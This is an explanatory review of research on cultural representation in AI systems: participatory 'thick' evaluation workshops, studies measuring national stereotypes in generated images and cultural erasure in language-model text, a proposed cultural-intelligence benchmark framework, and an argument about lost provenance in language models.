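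The participants' comments are much more useful than the score. The person who gave the score said that the children's clothes looked normal, but that the mother looked European and a boy seemed to be wearing a sari. Another said that the clothes were Tamil, the lanterns looked Chinese and nothing represented the Sinhalese new year. The image was incoherent because it mixed several cultures, and it lacked the symbols that would identify the festival.

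Discussion could also reveal differences that an average score would hide. Both of these critics listed Sinhala as their language, but Sri Lanka's Tamils celebrate new year at the same time in April. Tamil clothes would be wrong in a picture of a Sinhalese family but reasonable in a picture of a Sri Lankan one. A Tamil participant might have defended the clothes and still objected to the lanterns.

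### Disagreement, cost and scale

Workshop participants often disagreed, sometimes because of gaps in their knowledge. Those from northern Pakistan described very different ways of celebrating the spring festival of Nauroz, including one with egg-breaking contests, and a woman from Punjab had never heard of the festival in Lahore or Karachi. Participants filled these gaps by talking to one another.

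It also helped with disputes about what images should show, although not every discussion ended in agreement. One Pakistani participant said pictures of women should show the culture and not "a small minority of women", and another replied that one picture in four could show a woman from a modern society. Others discussed whether to leave out electricity poles and stray cats. One woman thought ambassadors would want a whitewashed Pakistan, but she wanted to keep the cats. A Kashmiri participant said adding women in hijabs may count as diversity in the West, but most people where she lives are Muslim, so diversity there would mean showing Muslims without hijabs and women of other faiths.

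Qadri and colleagues see these disputes as useful information because they reveal choices that a single score hides. However, a developer still has to decide what the model will draw, and the paper leaves the question of how the results should shape the design of AI systems to future research. The suggestion of one picture in four came from a thick discussion, but it is a number that a developer could check with a thin test.

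It is also unclear how well the participants represent their communities. The local partners recruited a varied group that included religious minorities and transgender people, but 30 of the 37 participants were under 35, and 31 reported undergraduate or postgraduate education. Several participants complained that the images made their countries look old-fashioned. Older people in villages might not share that complaint, or might have a different idea of what is old-fashioned.

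The time and repetition these studies require are probably a bigger problem than their cost, which is another common objection. The 36 participants in the 2023 study received $300 each, less than $11,000 in total, which is a trivial sum for a large AI company. The later workshops took roughly 150 hours of participants' time, plus the work of recruiting, translating and analysing, and covered only three countries. A company would have to repeat much of this for each new model, whereas it can rerun an automated test in hours.

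Qadri and colleagues concede that thick evaluation does not scale well, but answer that a scalable test is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. They say developers need both thick and thin tests. They hypothesize that thin tests suit landmarks such as the Lotus Tower and thick ones suit coherence and connotation, though this still needs testing. They want researchers to state what they mean by representation before measuring it, develop the measures with the communities being represented, and include group discussion alongside benchmarks. This seems right as far as it goes, because a benchmark can count only the failures someone has already thought to look for.

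Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues reached a similar position in *Computational Hermeneutics* (April 2026), without citing the thick-evaluation paper. They draw on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to argue that meaning depends on context, that several interpretations can be valid at once, and that interpretations naturally conflict. They therefore want benchmarks to run over several exchanges, involve people and take account of cultural context. The agreement is encouraging but not fully independent, because both papers rely on Geertz and Hall. Kommers and colleagues also report no experiment of their own.

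They are more hopeful about benchmarks, which they see as a way for humanities scholars to influence how AI develops. One of their examples is a test of cultural expectations with more than 10,000 human annotations. Local judgements can evidently be collected on a much larger scale than in a four-hour workshop, but annotators who work separately cannot change one another's minds, which participants in Qadri's workshops sometimes did.

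## Measuring culture in AI systems and explaining what AI changes

Besides running workshops, Qadri has co-written studies that count what appears in hundreds or thousands of AI outputs, enough to measure how often a model repeats a trope.

### Stereotypes in images of 135 nationalities

*ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a text-to-image model drew people as national stereotypes. Qadri and Denton were among its eight authors. The team started with SeeGULL, an existing collection of stereotypes about nationalities. A picture can show some of these, such as a sombrero for Mexicans, but not others, such as intelligence for Chinese people. Three annotators judged each of the collection's 1,994 attributes, and the researchers kept the 385 that all three thought a picture could show.

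The researchers then used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, to generate 15 images of a person from each of 135 groups. Annotators saw each image with a list of attributes, half of them stereotypes about that nationality and half chosen at random as a baseline, and marked the ones they could see. On average across the groups, they marked stereotypes three times as often as random attributes, and for Nigerians 27 times as often. They marked about half of the images of Bangladeshis as "poor".

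Images with a high ratio are not always offensive. For Swedes and Danes the ratio was infinite, because annotators saw some of the stereotypes and none of the random attributes. Yet images of them were among the least offensive, while images of Jordanians, Gabonese and Laotians were among the most offensive.

The team also tried asking for people who did not fit the stereotype. Images of "a rich Bangladeshi person" looked much like images of a poor one, while images of rich and poor Swiss people looked quite different. To check this across all 135 groups, the researchers used another AI model, CLIP, to score the similarity between images. For 121 groups, images from a neutral prompt were closer to the stereotyped images than to images from prompts that did not fit the stereotype. CLIP also learned from web images, so it may share some of the biases the researchers were using it to detect.

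These figures describe one old model. Jha and colleagues expected other models to behave similarly but did not test them. They could find only stereotypes that SeeGULL already listed, and their annotators all lived in the United States, although they identified with different nationalities. They recommended that later studies involve the communities that stereotypes harm.

### Cultural erasure in language models

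Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, did similar counting with text. They took the idea of erasure from media studies, where the sociologist Gaye Tuchman had written of the "symbolic annihilation" of groups that the media ignore or caricature. They divide erasure into omission, where a culture does not appear at all, and simplification, where only one dimension of it appears.

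To test for simplification, the researchers asked PaLM, a Google language model, to describe 50 cities. They used five prompts for each city and collected ten answers to each prompt, which made 2,500 descriptions. In December 2022, professional data labellers in India marked which of nine themes, including culture, economy, history and social issues, appeared in each description. Three labellers rated each description, and a theme counted if at least two of them marked it.

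About half of the 50 cities were in Africa or Asia, but they filled nine of the ten lowest places for culture and only two of the ten highest. For economy, they filled seven of the ten highest places and two of the ten lowest. Qadri and colleagues connect this with an old habit in Western media of presenting Europe and North America as places of culture and the Global South as a place of economic development.

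Culture, however, appeared in 21.4 per cent of the model's descriptions of African cities and economy in 20.0 per cent, so the descriptions were not mainly economic. But economy came up significantly more often for Africa than for any other continent, and culture significantly less often than for Europe, North America or Latin America. The 21.4 per cent looks very low because one of the five prompts was explicitly about the city's culture, so culture could still have appeared in 20 per cent of descriptions if the model had mentioned it only in response to that prompt.

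To test for omission, the researchers asked PaLM 2, the next version, which city an imaginary traveller should visit. They gave the traveller one of seven interests, including art, history and museums, and set the model up in four ways, for example as a chatbot or a tutor. They collected 280 answers.

| Region | Share of answers mentioning it | City mentioned most (share of the region's mentions) |
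|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe | 49% | Rome (39%) |
| Western Europe | 41% | Paris (94%) |
| Eastern Asia | 41% | Tokyo (49%) |
| Northern Europe | 28% | London (100%) |
| Southern Asia | 9% | Varanasi (68%) |
| Northern Africa | 3% | Marrakech (60%) |
| Australia and New Zealand | 3% | Sydney (100%) |
| Central, Eastern and Western Africa | 0% | None |

Central Asia, the Caribbean and three Pacific regions also got no mentions. Southern Asia did well only when the traveller wanted a spiritual journey, and African cities came up mostly for "authentic places".

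Both models are now several generations old. The researchers acknowledge that the labellers may not have known enough about all 50 cities. It is also hard to say what the travel figures should have been. Any short list of cities leaves out most of the world, and Australia and New Zealand did as badly as Northern Africa.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, raise this problem in a review of nine papers on erasure in language technology. They argue that anyone measuring erasure should specify six things:

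- who or what the system may be erasing
- which outputs to examine
- the historical or social pattern that makes the erasure harmful
- what knowledge the outputs ought to reflect
- what a better output would be
- how the actual output plays its subject down by comparison.

They praise the 2025 paper for describing the historical pattern in detail. But they could not find a description of what a better output would be, and had to infer that Qadri and colleagues might want equal amounts of cultural information about every place. They also caution that a definition designed for one setting may not suit another.

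The gap would matter to a developer whose model suggests places to travel. For someone who likes art, the model could spread its suggestions evenly across regions, favour cities with many museums, or first ask where the traveller lives. Each approach would give a different erasure score, and Qadri and colleagues do not say which is best. They do say that statistical parity is not enough, because how a culture appears matters as well as whether it appears.

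### A framework for "cultural intelligence"

By 2026, many separate tests measured what AI systems knew about aspects of culture such as food, etiquette and festivals. Dev and colleagues propose a framework to bring these tests together. They divide culture into what people make, what they do, and what they think or know, a practical list that avoids the long academic argument over what culture is. They define cultural intelligence as a system's ability to notice when a question depends on culture ("cultural sensing"), work out which culture is relevant ("cultural scoping") and give a good answer ("cultural fluency"). A good answer needs accurate knowledge, a fair picture of the variety within a culture, and tact.

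Suppose a user asks a model to describe a typical breakfast in India. The model should detect that the answer depends on culture and that the question covers all of India. It should then mention parathas in the north and idli or dosa in the south, because choosing one would reduce a large country to a single dish.

Nobody can observe cultural intelligence directly, so Dev and colleagues draw on the theory of validity, which psychologists use to ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to. They follow a version by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, which has four levels: a broad and disputed idea, a precise definition of it, observable indicators, and scores. Keeping these levels apart makes it easier to see what a score can support. For example, a model might answer every quiz question about Japanese holidays correctly and still write a rude business email in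 Japanese. Its quiz score would be accurate evidence of factual knowledge, but not of tact.

The framework has two kinds of indicator. Knowledge-based indicators check answers against facts, such as the ingredients of a regional dish. Perception-based indicators assess whether an answer is appropriate, and usually need human raters or an AI model that imitates them. The facts would come from databases such as Wikidata, from language models whose answers experts have checked, and from communities, who know things that nobody has put online. Dev and colleagues suggest combining indicators to suit the purpose rather than relying on a single overall score. For instance, evaluators could estimate how many errors a model makes in a given number of queries.

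The paper proposes a method but reports no results, so it gives no evidence on whether different raters would produce similar scores, or whether a high score would predict that a model works well for people in a particular place. Dev and colleagues themselves worry that users will trust high scores too much.

Communities also come into the process rather late. Dev and colleagues drew up their list of cultural topics from existing benchmarks, academic literature and a language model's suggestions, and some of the authors then reviewed it. In their global survey, van Liemt and colleagues instead took their working definitions of culture from the people they surveyed, and they recommend paying attention to religion and tradition as well as geography. Dev and colleagues developed their list mainly with geographical cultures in mind. Van Liemt and Shelby worked on both papers.

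One of the framework's examples shows how a test can build in a generalisation. A user asks how to disagree with a boss in a meeting. The ideal model asks for context, then recommends direct debate to a Dutch user and an indirect approach or a private conversation to a Japanese user. A benchmark that rewards these answers also rewards a familiar stereotype about each country. The advice may be sensible on average, but many Dutch employees would be unwise to debate their boss directly.

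### Numbers and interpretation in Qadri's work

These projects are in some tension with Qadri's case for thick evaluation. In that 2025 paper, she and her colleagues list the 2024 stereotype study, which she co-authored, among work that often leaves "representation" unexamined or only implicitly defined. She then joined a project to assess culture "at scale".

The criticism is partly fair. The 2024 study defined a stereotype clearly enough, as an attribute that SeeGULL lists and annotators can see. It did not say what a good picture of a Bangladeshi person would be, and it left developers to decide which stereotypes to avoid. But it did not set out to measure representation as a whole, and it warned against using its data to declare a model free of stereotypes. The thick-evaluation workshops partly carried out the study's recommendation to involve communities.

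The co-authored papers also may not give Qadri's full opinion. She was sixth of eight authors on the stereotype study, and the framework has even more. The abstract of her 2023 benchmark paper, on her Google Research page, is a better guide because she is the paper's only listed author. It recommends several tiers of evaluation, so she wanted to improve benchmarks at the time rather than abolish them.

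The two approaches could work well together. A developer could turn the 2023 participants' complaint about headscarves into several hundred prompts, count the headscarves in each new model's images, and go back to the participants when the numbers changed. The developer would need the count to know whether the next model was any better, and might need the discussion to learn that participants accepted headscarves in a picture of Eid.

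They are harder to reconcile when someone has to set a target. The framework includes an indicator for variety within a culture, but a developer must still decide how much variety is right, and people from that culture may disagree. Dev and colleagues say that a combination of knowledge-based and perception-based indicators can form a "thick evaluation". They use the term more loosely than the 2025 paper, where participants talked to one another and helped decide what counted as good. A person who rates answers alone on a fixed scale can do neither, and an AI judge trained on those ratings is even further removed from that kind of discussion.

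Kommers and colleagues make the objection more strongly, arguing that culture is a changing, contested space in which people make meaning, not a variable to measure. Dev and colleagues partly accept this. They note that people challenge their own communities' norms and that a test of conformity could reinforce oppressive ones. They propose writing the norms down so that developers can follow the desirable ones and override the harmful ones. This is useful, but it gives developers considerable power over other people's arguments about norms. The 2025 paper objects to that power, so the framework would need some way for communities to challenge the developers' choices.

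### Historical analogies for AI

In *AI is (not) the new*, a paper for a 2026 workshop on culture and AI, Qadri and colleagues ask how AI changes the way people find and trust knowledge. Writers often compare AI with the printing press, electricity or steam power without saying how it resembles them. A comparison with the printing press might be about the number of copies, the threat to established authorities or the speed of change, and each of these suggests a different policy.

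The paper breaks a comparison into three coordinates. The "epistemic site" is the activity that the technology affects. The telegraph, for example, brought news faster, and in commodity markets it also made modern financial speculation possible. The "governing logic" is the principle by which the technology organises knowledge, and the "technical mechanism" is how it does this. A card catalogue and a search engine have the same logic, since both point to sources, but very different mechanisms.

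Qadri and colleagues also separate structural consequences from contingent ones. A structural consequence follows from the mechanism itself, as identical copies follow from printing. A contingent consequence depends on people and institutions. For example, the Reformation's split of the Catholic Church needed translators and the protection of local princes as well as the printing press.

Their main example compares a library catalogue with a large language model, which both belong to the same site, the discovery of information. A student who wants to know why motorbike taxis became popular in Jakarta can get the title, author and shelf number of a book from the catalogue. At the shelf, the student may also see when the book was written and notice a more useful one beside it. If two books disagree, the student has to decide which to believe.

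During training, a language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to predict the next token. When the student asks the question, the model infers a probable answer from patterns across its training data and produces it one token at a time. The student gets a finished paragraph with no author or address. Claims from a careful history and an internet forum can appear in the same confident prose, and the student has no neighbouring books to come across. Qadri and colleagues conclude that this loss of provenance, the record of where a claim came from, is structural.

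They make a similar argument about encyclopedias. An encyclopedia's editors decide what matters, and readers can identify and criticise them, as eighteenth-century readers did with Diderot. A language model's summary reflects what is common in its data and how developers have adjusted the model. No one person answers for a claim, and the reader cannot see which views were marginal or where experts disagreed.

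### Whether lost provenance is structural

Many AI systems now search for documents and cite them, but Qadri and colleagues say this makes the loss partial rather than eliminating it. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages and the model blends them into a new text. Users mostly read that text instead of the sources.

This reply is only partly convincing. A student given a link has the chance to check whether the source supports the claim, much as a library user does, even if they never open it. The reply is more convincing for citations that software adds after the model has answered from its weights. Such a link may lead to a document that supports the claim, but it does not show where the model got the claim. The paper has no evidence on how often people open the links. Its argument is therefore strongest for answers without retrieval, and for systems with retrieval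 it depends heavily on their design.

Researchers are also trying to trace outputs back to training data. *DebugLM* (2026) supports the structural view, since it describes the explicit link to the data as lost once training compresses the data into weights. Methods applied after training can only estimate this link, and their estimates become unstable when a model goes through several stages of training. But some of the loss comes from poor record-keeping. Training computes how each example would change the model's weights, and the software then discards this information. The method in *Traceprop* (2026) saves a compressed record during training, which avoids one or two extra passes through the data later.

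Estimates can also be quite good. For *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), researchers nudged one version of a model towards a given answer and another away from it, then looked at how well each predicted the training examples. Their results agreed strongly with tests in which they retrained models from scratch.

Other recent work on tracing outputs to training data is less encouraging. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) was meant to be easy to inspect, but its developers still trace outputs by looking for similar passages in the training data, because calculating each passage's real influence was impractical at that size. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes a design that traces individual tokens, but leaves tracing whole documents to future work. *On Representational and Functional Alignment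 of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method gave the answer they wanted.

Even a good estimate of influence differs from a catalogue entry, because thousands of documents may each have had a small effect on a sentence, and the most influential one may not contain the claim. So Qadri and colleagues seem right that a language model does not keep pointers to its sources as a catalogue does. But how much an auditor can reconstruct about a sentence's sources depends on what developers record and publish.

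The paper largely concedes this. It calls the line between structural and contingent "contestable", and asks whether AI is opaque by nature or because companies have not published their training data, built tools for auditors or invested enough in understanding how models work. It even includes opacity among the defaults that are "still choices". This is less contradictory than it sounds, because a society can choose where to use a technology even if it cannot choose all the consequences.

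### Proposals for governance

Qadri and colleagues propose dealing with structural consequences by changing the systems themselves. For example, developers could limit a model to what it has retrieved, or use it only to search and summarise a fixed database that auditors can inspect. Qadri and colleagues also want rules to protect older sources of knowledge in critical infrastructure, but they do not say which services count as critical or who would enforce the rules.

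The first two proposals are close to the retrieval systems that the paper criticises, because a model that summarises a fixed database still turns its sources into new prose. But an auditor can compare the summary with a known set of documents, which is impossible when the answer could have come from anywhere in the training data.

The authors argue that AI is changing what it means to look something up, so governments and institutions must decide which features of the older systems are worth keeping. They do not want to preserve every old way of finding things out. They want these decisions made soon, before people take the present defaults for granted.

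Qadri does not appear to have made any public statement on the wider debates over AI safety and alignment.
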